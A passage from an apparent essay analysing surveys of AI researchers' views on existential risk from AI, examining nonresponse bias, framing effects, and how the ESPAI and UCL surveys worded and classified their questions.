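AI Impacts first tested the effect of payment by putting the email addresses in random order, then offering payment to the first 1,003 people and none to the next 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The experiment could also have shown whether payment changes the mix of opinions, but Grace and colleagues report only its effect on the response rate. Even with 150 answers from each group, it could have detected a difference in the share of concerned people only if that difference was more than about ten percentage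 points.

Paying respondents can introduce a different selection bias, because $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a technology company. Christiano expects payment to reduce selection by opinion but make academics and junior people more likely to respond.

#### People who started but did not finish

ESPAI 2023 had very little item nonresponse, which is when people start a survey but skip questions or stop partway. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when AI will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%.

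AI Impacts calculated a worst case for its 2023 survey, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned people in the sample and the 5% who then skipped the extinction question were the least concerned of those remaining. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Dropouts and skipped questions therefore can't explain the 2023 result. The 2022 result is less secure because only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey.

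AI Impacts also takes the low dropout rate as evidence that objections to questions about extinction did not keep many researchers from taking the survey. If they had, some of those who started without knowing about the questions should have left on reaching them, and almost none did. This is decent evidence but weaker than it looks, because someone ten minutes into a survey who expects $50 at the end has a good reason to continue through questions she finds silly. She might well have deleted the email if she had known about them beforehand.

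The 95% leaves out another 492 people, 15% of those who opened the survey, who left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts thinks it likely that many of them had left before reaching it. Many probably got distracted. But if all 492 had objected to the subject and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, adding them to the sample would lower the share of respondents who put it at 5% or higher from 58% to 49%. Even this extreme assumption changes the result only slightly, though it does take the share below half.

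#### Who the silent researchers were

Grace and colleagues gathered public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who did their undergraduate study in Asia at 84%. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

None of these gaps can have inflated the results much. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their underrepresentation may have raised the figure for catastrophe. But only about one in ten of the researchers are women. Even if the share of concerned people were 20 points lower among women than among men, including the missing women would change the total by less than a point. The shortage of people who studied in Asia, whose median was higher, would if anything have lowered the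 results.

The most cited researchers seem about as worried as respondents overall. Of those with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, slightly more than in the whole sample. The share fell with experience, from 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect. The differences are small, but the share drops below half in the most experienced group.

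These checks compare people by career, gender and region, but those who answer could still differ from those who don't in their opinions, and more data on citations wouldn't reveal that. The National Research Council gives volunteering as an example. People who volunteer are more likely than others to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how common volunteering is. The same difference appears within demographic groups, so adjusting the sample to contain the right number of women or graduates doesn't correct the error.

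The comparison with volunteering is imperfect, because filling in a questionnaire for a stranger is itself a small act of volunteering, whereas worrying about extinction has no such direct link with answering a paid survey on AI progress. But a weaker link would be enough to bring *k* above 1.37.

#### People who had thought little about it

The best evidence for AI Impacts' case comes from the respondents least interested in the subject. Among those who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median answer was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

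People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have taken part to warn the world about it. AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to answer, and a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But safety researchers must be a small part of the sample, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the subject. Even if we removed that whole 10.3% and assumed they had all given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have put the chance at 5% or more.

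The test can't exclude selection within the group that had thought little about AI risk. Suppose two researchers have never read anything on the subject, but one vaguely feels that powerful machines could go badly wrong, while the other vaguely feels that this is science fiction. If people like the first are slightly more inclined to open an email about the future of AI, the group's median will be too high, even though neither researcher is an activist. Response rates of 17% for people like the first and 12% for people like the second would be enough to create a false majority.

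The test also checks for bias in only one direction. Removing enthusiasts from the sample shows how much their answers affect the results, but it doesn't show how the sceptics who refused to take part would have answered.

### The people who refused

At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American*, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He stayed out because of an opinion that is probably connected with the answers he would have given, which is how nonresponse bias arises.

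One refusal doesn't show how common such refusals are, and the same article describes two researchers whose cases differ. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking her to do more work. Her reason had nothing to do with risk, but she suspects that surveys overrepresent junior people as a result, because they get less email. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the questions about extinction as strongly as Dietterich did, but he took part and regretted it only afterwards, so the sample does include some sceptics.

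In 2024, AI Impacts tried to count refusals by adding a link for people to say why they were not taking the survey. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, twelve used it. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, among other reasons. They did not want such research to encourage calls to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Two out of twelve is about 17%, but with so few answers the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The twelve are also an unusual group, because they refused a survey and then volunteered to explain why. The other reasons are hard to interpret. AI Impacts admits that someone who says she has no time might have found the time if she had been more worried.

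AI Impacts suggests that opinion might account for about 10% of nonresponse, though it considers even this unlikely, and says the effect on the results would be small. If 10% of nonrespondents declined because of their views and would all have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, and the rest resemble the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%. If the proportion were 17%, as in the poll, the share would fall to just under 50%. These changes are small, as AI Impacts says, but the reported majority is small enough that the second would eliminate it.

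Both sides of the forum debate also appealed to personal impressions of the field. The critic, lilly, mentioned two friends who are computer science professors, one of whom felt that ESPAI's results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. Christiano said the results fitted his impressions of academic opinion. Grace asked why anyone should consider such impressions less biased than a survey. She has a point, because people choose their friends and colleagues much less randomly than AI Impacts chose the researchers it contacted.

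### Selection in the UCL survey

Researchers have argued much less about who answered the UCL survey, although it has more room for bias. Three in ten people who started it did not finish. Of the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed, 542 left the question about their greatest worry blank. The survey offered no payment, so people with little interest in the subject had less reason to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison between respondents and non-respondents, but they say some self-selection is likely, since people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

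It is unclear whether self-selection would raise or lower the share of respondents who named existential risk (3.4%). A survey about AI and society might attract people who care about bias, jobs and misinformation, which would make the figure too low. It might equally attract people with any strong fear about AI, including existential risk.

Still, the formula shows that a plausible difference in response rates cannot fully explain the gap between the two surveys. If researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk had answered a third as often as everyone else, their true share would still be only 9.5%, although that would put existential risk near the top of the list, just behind malicious use and misuse.

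### A test that could settle it

In the forum discussion, lilly proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. If the response rate doubled to 30%, this would cost $120,000, less than the survey's actual payments. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that the response rate had, if anything, gone down. Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure the bias. AI Impacts says it could still try paying some people much more than $50.

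Paying people to reply can help test whether those who ignore a survey hold different views. The best version of this test would assign the payments at random. Suppose one group is offered $50 and another $500. Random assignment means that the two groups hold the same opinions on average before anyone replies. Any difference between their results must then come from the extra people who replied because of the larger offer, provided that the money doesn't change what people say.

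For example, suppose 15% of researchers answer for $50, and 58% of them give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 40% answer for $500, and only 45% of them do. If everyone who accepts $50 would also accept $500, the share among the additional respondents must be much lower, about 37%. That would be strong evidence that worried people are more likely to answer the ordinary survey. If the share stayed at 58% while participation more than doubled, it would be hard to maintain that the bias is large.

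Such a test needn't cost more than the survey itself. If AI Impacts offered $500 to 500 people and half accepted, it would pay $125,000 and get 250 answers, enough to estimate the share of researchers who hold a given view to within about six percentage points. The main danger is that well-paid researchers would ignore $500 as readily as they ignored $100.

A cheaper alternative is to contact a random sample of nonrespondents and ask them one question about risk. Groves and Couper calculate that a handful of nonrespondents is enough to reveal the bias when many people did not respond and they differ greatly from those who did, but that detecting small differences requires hundreds or thousands. The National Research Council warns that a follow-up survey also needs a high response rate, or it will suffer from the same nonresponse bias it was meant to measure.

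In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues studied a survey about the labour market during the COVID-19 pandemic that offered randomly chosen payments. They linked it to administrative records, so they knew the true situation of both participants and non-participants. The two groups differed greatly, even after the team adjusted for observable characteristics, and the random payments alone were enough to detect this bias.

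Correcting the bias proved much harder. *Selection in Surveys* reports that existing statistical methods gave either ranges too wide to be useful or estimates far from the truth. The team could see this only because it had records to check the results against. Random payments could show whether ESPAI's respondents are more worried than their colleagues, but probably not what the whole field thinks, because nobody keeps a record of what AI researchers believe about extinction.

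## How wording changes the answer

Researchers may answer a question differently when its wording changes. Survey teams can measure this much more easily than nonresponse bias, because they can experiment on the people who reply. They write two versions of a question and randomly assign one to each respondent. Apart from chance differences, the two groups hold the same opinions, and any bias in who replied affects both equally. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause. When both versions ask about the same thing, the difference is called a framing effect.

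Statisticians judge the role of chance by comparing the gap between two averages with its standard error:

standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers in a group vary, and *n* is the number of people in the group. Chance alone rarely produces a gap more than twice the standard error.

Comparing separate surveys does not isolate the effect of wording, because the respondents differ too. In a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% of American voters considered mass unemployment from AI an important concern. In ESPAI 2023, 47% of respondents said the same of near-full automation leaving most people "economically powerless". Grace and colleagues suggest that the more extreme wording explains part of the gap, but voters may also worry more about jobs than AI researchers do.

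### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap between similar questions in ESPAI 2023 concerned when machines will outperform people at work. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions covered what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching the first point by 2047, based on 1,714 usable answers, and the second by 2116, based on 774.

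Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, and the gap was even larger in 2016 and 2022. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can examine patients, operate, deal with complications and do every other part of a surgeon's work better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. If anything, the date for occupations should come first, because "every task" might include things that nobody does for a living.

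Not everyone accepts this reasoning. In a comment on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), Connacher Murphy of the institute, which runs expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, wrote that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same thing. A job may involve more than its separate tasks, such as deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for the result. But deciding what to do next is also a task, and the rest seems unlikely to delay automation by another seven decades.

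Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but differences between the two sets of questions could have contributed. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a war or a ban to interrupt research would give a later date for occupations. People in the occupations group also had to estimate when machines would be able to do four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for the whole economy.

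In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have given the date when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instructions. Because respondents were randomly assigned, we can tell that something about the occupations version pushed the dates back, but not which feature did. To find out, AI Impacts would have to vary the features one at a time, for example by giving half of the occupations group the same assurance about science.

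The averaging method may also have widened the gap. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve showing the probability of reaching the goal by each year, and averaged the curves. They recorded "never" as 100 million years. If 30% of people say machines will never be able to do every job, the average curve reaches 50% only when the other 70% are, on average, about 71% sure that machines can. That could be decades after the year they give it an even chance. At the 10% level, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

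In a third approach, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. Human-level performance in one area is a smaller achievement than automating all work, so these figures need not match exactly, but answers this far apart suggest that many respondents had no firm date in mind.

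### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts ran a cleaner experiment on the format of its questions about dates. It asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for the probability of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely success was within each of three periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about every task.

Both formats ask about the same curve, the probability that machines can do every task within a given number of years. Half of the respondents give the number of years at which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years. A researcher who sees an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" in one format and "50%" in the other.

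Respondents given fixed probabilities expected an even chance after 17 years, while those given fixed periods expected it after 34, twice as long. Both groups read the same definition, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. AI Impacts had found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. A list that runs to 40 years may make distant dates seem more natural. People may also hesitate to give a probability as high as 50%, while those given fixed probabilities have to name a year for it.

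Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally and get a date of 2047. If they had used only one format, they would have reported about 2040 or about 2057.

Some evidence favours fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and had them forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. When people gave values for fixed probabilities, those who forecast well in the first survey tended to do well in the fifth, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was only 0.26 when people assigned probabilities to fixed ranges of values.

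Fixed probabilities therefore seem better for identifying skilled forecasters, but this does not show that they give more accurate averages, especially for a technology that may be decades away. Some participants also found them confusing and gave numbers that fell where they should have risen. ESPAI's respondents made similar mistakes, and Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers, from 206 people, in which the probability of reaching a goal fell over time.

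### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of its question about extinction. About half were asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter were asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause that outcome. The remaining quarter were asked the first question with a limit of 100 years.

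Earlier in the survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". It gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

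| Question in ESPAI 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more to each of these questions, and AI Impacts reasonably concludes that this result does not depend on one wording. The other statistics vary more. The highest mean is more than twice the lowest, and the share giving at least 10% is a majority for only one wording.

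The general question about AI advances causing human extinction includes extinction through loss of control, as well as other routes, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Answers to it should therefore be at least as high as answers about loss of control alone, but the mean for loss of control was 3.2 percentage points higher. The standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In the 2022 survey, the mean was also higher for loss of control (20.5%) than for the general question (15.7%), although only about 150 people answered each version.

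Each respondent saw only one wording, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have given the two groups the same beliefs on average, which means the wording must have affected their answers. Naming a cause may have made catastrophe easier to imagine. The sentence is also easy to misread, and a hurried respondent might give the probability that people will be unable to control AI, whether or not extinction follows.

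The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Here, the share giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, which moved it past half and doubled the median.

Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10%, as logic requires, but only slightly. If the means are taken at face value, almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. That makes sense if machines will outperform people at every task by about 2047, but much less sense if they won't be able to do every job until 2116. Some respondents may also have paid little attention to the limit.

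The answers to the five-outcome question are harder to reconcile with the others. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the estimates. Yet the mean was 9%, little more than half the mean for the general extinction question. About one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more, whereas at least a quarter gave a chance of 29% or more when AI Impacts asked about loss of control.

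The difference may arise partly because some people don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. The format probably matters too. Someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes can raise the figure for catastrophe only by lowering another. A person with no firm view may also start from an even split and adjust from there. An even split gives catastrophe 20% when there are five outcomes, but 50% when the only options are catastrophe and no catastrophe.

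### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity, so nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to each. A respondent who says 5% might mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment without extinction, or 0.1% and 4.9%.

Grace sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. In her experience, AI researchers often express more concern about other outcomes. She also points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that people may think of different causes for each word, such as an engineered virus for "extinction" and governments gradually handing their decisions to machines for "disempowerment".

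The survey doesn't define "similarly permanent and severe" either. Respondents may imagine different outcomes, such as machines keeping people as something like pets, or a dictator using AI to stay in power forever. The phrase "of the human species" arguably excludes the second outcome, because the dictator is human.

Karger and colleagues' 2022 tournament asked about extinction alone, and the AI experts' median was 3%. The median for ESPAI's 100-year question was 5%. We would expect this difference if part of the 5% refers to disempowerment, but the tournament had too few AI experts to measure such a small difference. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking a random group of respondents about extinction only. With about 650 people in each group, as in the present versions, the survey could detect a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points between the means.

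Asking people whether they agree with a statement, instead of asking for a number, creates a different ambiguity. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The statement covers disasters well short of extinction, and respondents had to decide how likely an event must be to count as plausible.

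### Percentages and odds

The most extreme effect of wording comes from a survey of people who weren't AI researchers, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the 2022 tournament. Williams and the institute say the respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Another version gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median in that version was 1 in 15 million, according to Bouchard.

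The estimate in percentages was 750,000 times higher. Grace and colleagues describe the estimates as being about existential risk from AI, while Bouchard describes them as being about human extinction in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the examples and the format at the same time, and readers who commented on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed to the format, reasoning that people usually see percentages used for substantial chances, as in elections, and odds used for tiny ones, as in lotteries. Another pointed to the examples and suggested swapping them, so that some people would see lightning deaths as 0.0003% and others would see a coin toss as 1 in 2. Testing all four combinations of format and examples would show how much each contributed.

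It isn't clear which version came closer to people's real beliefs. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's own figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the format, ESPAI's 5% is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they are this sensitive. Someone whose real guess is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a tiny chance. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared in only one study, and the odds format may not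 be the more reliable one.

Her last argument concerns people who have thought a lot about AI's effects on society. They have had more opportunity to compare extinction with other rare events. If such comparisons drastically lowered estimates, this group should have given lower numbers than the rest, but its median was higher, at 9%.

The arguments about whole numbers and high answers show that people who write 5% are probably not rounding up a tiny number they already have in mind. But the college graduates probably weren't either, and their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages. Many of them may have had no number in mind. They may have wanted to say "possible but unlikely" and picked a figure that seemed small enough in the format they were given. Grace's arguments don't rule this out for researchers who had barely thought about the subject.

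People who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median answer, which is better evidence because their views should be firmer. It is still not conclusive, since they may have thought about the subject more because they were already worried.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts because most of them already had views on the risks. This applies less to ESPAI, where many respondents had had at most a few conversations about the subject. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' quantitative training may protect them from the effect, which is plausible. But even an effect far smaller than the one among the graduates could matter. If the odds format lowered researchers' answers by one order of magnitude rather than almost six, the median would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

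Murphy considers the graduates' result a problem of measuring very low probabilities, distinct from the general influence of wording. That is a good reason not to distrust every survey question because of this result, but the problem does arise with questions about extinction. A randomised test on AI researchers would be much more informative than these arguments. In November 2025, Murphy said the institute was including tests of wording and answer format in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts who repeatedly answer forecasting questions.

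### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Some researchers object more to the perspective behind ESPAI's questions than to their format. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He told Scientific American that not every researcher assumes this, and that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

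The assumption can inflate a result if a reader forgets about it. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing and, if they do, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of the risk from them is 5%, but her answer under the assumption is 10%. Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the five-outcome question included the assumption. The other three, about extinction, had higher means. The assumption therefore can't explain the 5% median for extinction, unless respondents carried it over from the earlier five-outcome question.

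Respondents who rejected the assumption could not skip the five-outcome question and continue with the survey. They could enter zero, though, and about 36% of respondents gave zero probability to at least one of the two extreme outcomes.

Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it, and that it described AI's abilities and timing too vaguely. Vague questions make answers harder to interpret, because respondents each have to imagine their own scenario. But when AI Impacts named loss of control as the cause, the estimates went up, so more detail would not necessarily have produced lower estimates.

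AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents had considered everyday risks before the survey first mentioned extinction. These were the people who rated the eleven troubling scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

- false information such as deepfakes, 86%
- manipulation of public opinion, 79%
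- dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73%
- authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, 73%
- worsening economic inequality, 71%

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the survey was only about extinction, but a weaker answer to the charge of bias, because all eleven scenarios were bad and reading them may have made respondents more worried. Some of the scenarios also went beyond everyday risks. One described an AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and another described such systems becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in decisions.

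AI Impacts showed the scenarios to a randomly chosen group of respondents before asking them about extinction. Comparing their answers about extinction with everyone else's would show whether the list made people more or less worried. The anonymised data are public, so critics could make this comparison.

AI Impacts tested whether the examples in one of its survey questions biased the answers. It asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half saw four examples of this research, including work on long-term existential risks. The other half also saw a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. If the original list had put off researchers who care mainly about present harms, the fifth example should have increased support. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, a difference chance could easily explain.

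Bouchard makes a similar complaint about LEAP. One of its questions offered three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even in the slowest, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard thinks the lack of a scenario with little or no progress may have pushed answers towards faster progress. Murphy replied that the panel had to choose the best match, so a person expecting less progress could still choose the slowest scenario. He added that some panellists thought this scenario had already come true. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell how much a question's wording biases the results without trying a second version.

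Grace's main defence is that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This justifies the topic but does not settle whether the wording is neutral. Some questions do lean towards concern. In one, AI Impacts summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will carry out a request to the letter, even when the result is not what people wanted. It gave no counter-argument. It then asked whether this pointed to an important problem, and 54% said it was very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

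By contrast, the wording of another question suggested that concerns about AI could be mistaken. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

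## Asking for a probability and asking for the greatest worry

ESPAI asked respondents to estimate the probability of dangers that AI Impacts had chosen. The UCL team instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. This wording didn't lead them towards or away from extinction, but the team then had to classify the answers, so its figure of 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how it did so and partly on what researchers think.

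### Sorting 3,718 answers

O'Donovan and colleagues first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that did not address the question, and placed each answer in up to three. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer was assigned to roughly 1.4 categories.

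Malicious use was the most common worry, narrowly ahead of misuse. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, just behind "black box" systems whose reasoning people can't follow (3.8%).

Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories, but argues that the team's knowledge of debates about AI let it notice distinctions that software would miss. Researchers usually check such judgment by having a second person sort some of the answers independently and seeing how often the two agree. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such check, and some of the choices were close. For example, they classify "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" as misuse, which they define as incorrect or inappropriate use, but another reader might have chosen malicious use because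 of "the wrong hands". Misuse and malicious use were the two largest categories, and a few dozen such decisions could have reversed their order.

### Which answers count as existential

The team counted several closely related worries separately from existential risk. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, advanced AI (the development of superintelligent or sentient systems) 2.0%, and disempowerment 1.0%. One respondent in the disempowerment category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. ESPAI's question about extinction or "severe disempowerment" would cover that outcome if it were permanent, but the UCL figure for existential risk leaves this answer out unless the team also labeled it as existential risk.

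The four categories add up to 10.4%. This is an upper limit, because one answer could be in several of them. The lower limit is 4.0%, the size of the largest category, which would be the total if every answer in the other three also mentioned alignment or control.

| Greatest worry | Categories counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or another irreversible catastrophe | Existential risk | 3.4% |
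| The above, or AI that people cannot align or control | Also alignment and control | 4.0–7.4% |
| Any of the above, superintelligence or loss of human agency | Also advanced AI and disempowerment | 4.0–10.4% |
| Any of the above, or unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | Also safety | 4.0–12.0% |

The true share for the four categories is probably nearer the top of its range. O'Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for these add up to 26.8%, so overlap reduced the total by only about a fourteenth. The same reduction would turn 10.4% into 9.7%, but the overlap could be larger here, because someone who writes about extinction may be especially likely to mention control as well.

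Some answers in the wider group have little to do with existential risk. The alignment category, for example, includes a worry about high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share "our interests", which could refer to a bank's lending software. An answer in the advanced AI category reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." But in the safety category, one respondent warned that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready".

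The categories also mostly sort worries by their cause, whereas existential risk is defined by severity. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills everyone would fit under malicious use. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse gave specific cases, so we can't tell from the answers how many had a catastrophe in mind.

The best grouping depends on the claim. For the share of researchers whose greatest worry is extinction or something equally irreversible, 3.4% is the natural figure. But O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative risks. A fair test of that claim should also include alignment and control, which are central subjects of AI safety research. Karanam also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced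 AI. The correction still holds with these answers included, since about nine in ten researchers named something else, but the minority may be three times as large as the headline figure.

The order of the worries is less informative than their shares, because the order depends on how the worries are grouped. Merging the four categories could lift existential worries from sixteenth place to second, but a fair comparison would also merge other related worries. For example, power concentration, profit-driven development and the behaviour of technology companies would together reach up to 9.2%.

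### One researcher in two surveys

A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry. A newspaper could use her ESPAI answer to count her among the researchers who see a serious risk of extinction, and her UCL survey answer to count her among the roughly 97% who did not name existential risk.

It is less clear that misinformation *should* worry her more. One way to compare dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do. If misinformation is certain to do one unit of harm, a 5% chance of extinction is worse whenever extinction would do more than 20 units. Almost everyone would say that extinction is more than 20 times as bad as misinformation. If researchers worried in proportion to expected harm, the UCL result would suggest that few of them give extinction a probability anywhere near 5%.

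People don't seem to worry in this way, and attitudes to nuclear war during the Cold War are a good example. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about it. People did report fear when interviewers raised the subject, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. A survey that asked only for their greatest worry could easily have missed how likely they thought the war was and what they wanted governments to do.

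Fiske points out that there was no evidence people expected their own actions to make a difference. AI researchers have more influence over AI than the residents of Pittsburgh had over nuclear weapons, so the comparison is imperfect. But the Pittsburgh case shows that many people can give a disaster a high probability without dwelling on it.

ESPAI provides more direct evidence, because some of its respondents answered both kinds of question. Of the half who rated the eleven troubling scenarios, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information. In the whole sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance. If that share also holds for the half who rated the scenarios, at least 44% of them (86 + 58 − 100) gave both answers.

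When AI Impacts asked respondents how concerned they were about eleven scenarios, false information drew "extreme concern" from the largest share, and a catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals came only seventh. This order is broadly like the one in the UCL survey, but it came from the same people whose median probability of extinction was 5%. That is the best reason to think the surveys' results differ mainly because their questions did. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether a scenario concerned people because they thought it likely, disastrous or both.

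### What one worry leaves out

The UCL survey also had a closed question that let respondents choose several items from a list of ways AI might harm people's lives. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. When the same researchers answered the open question, only 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy.

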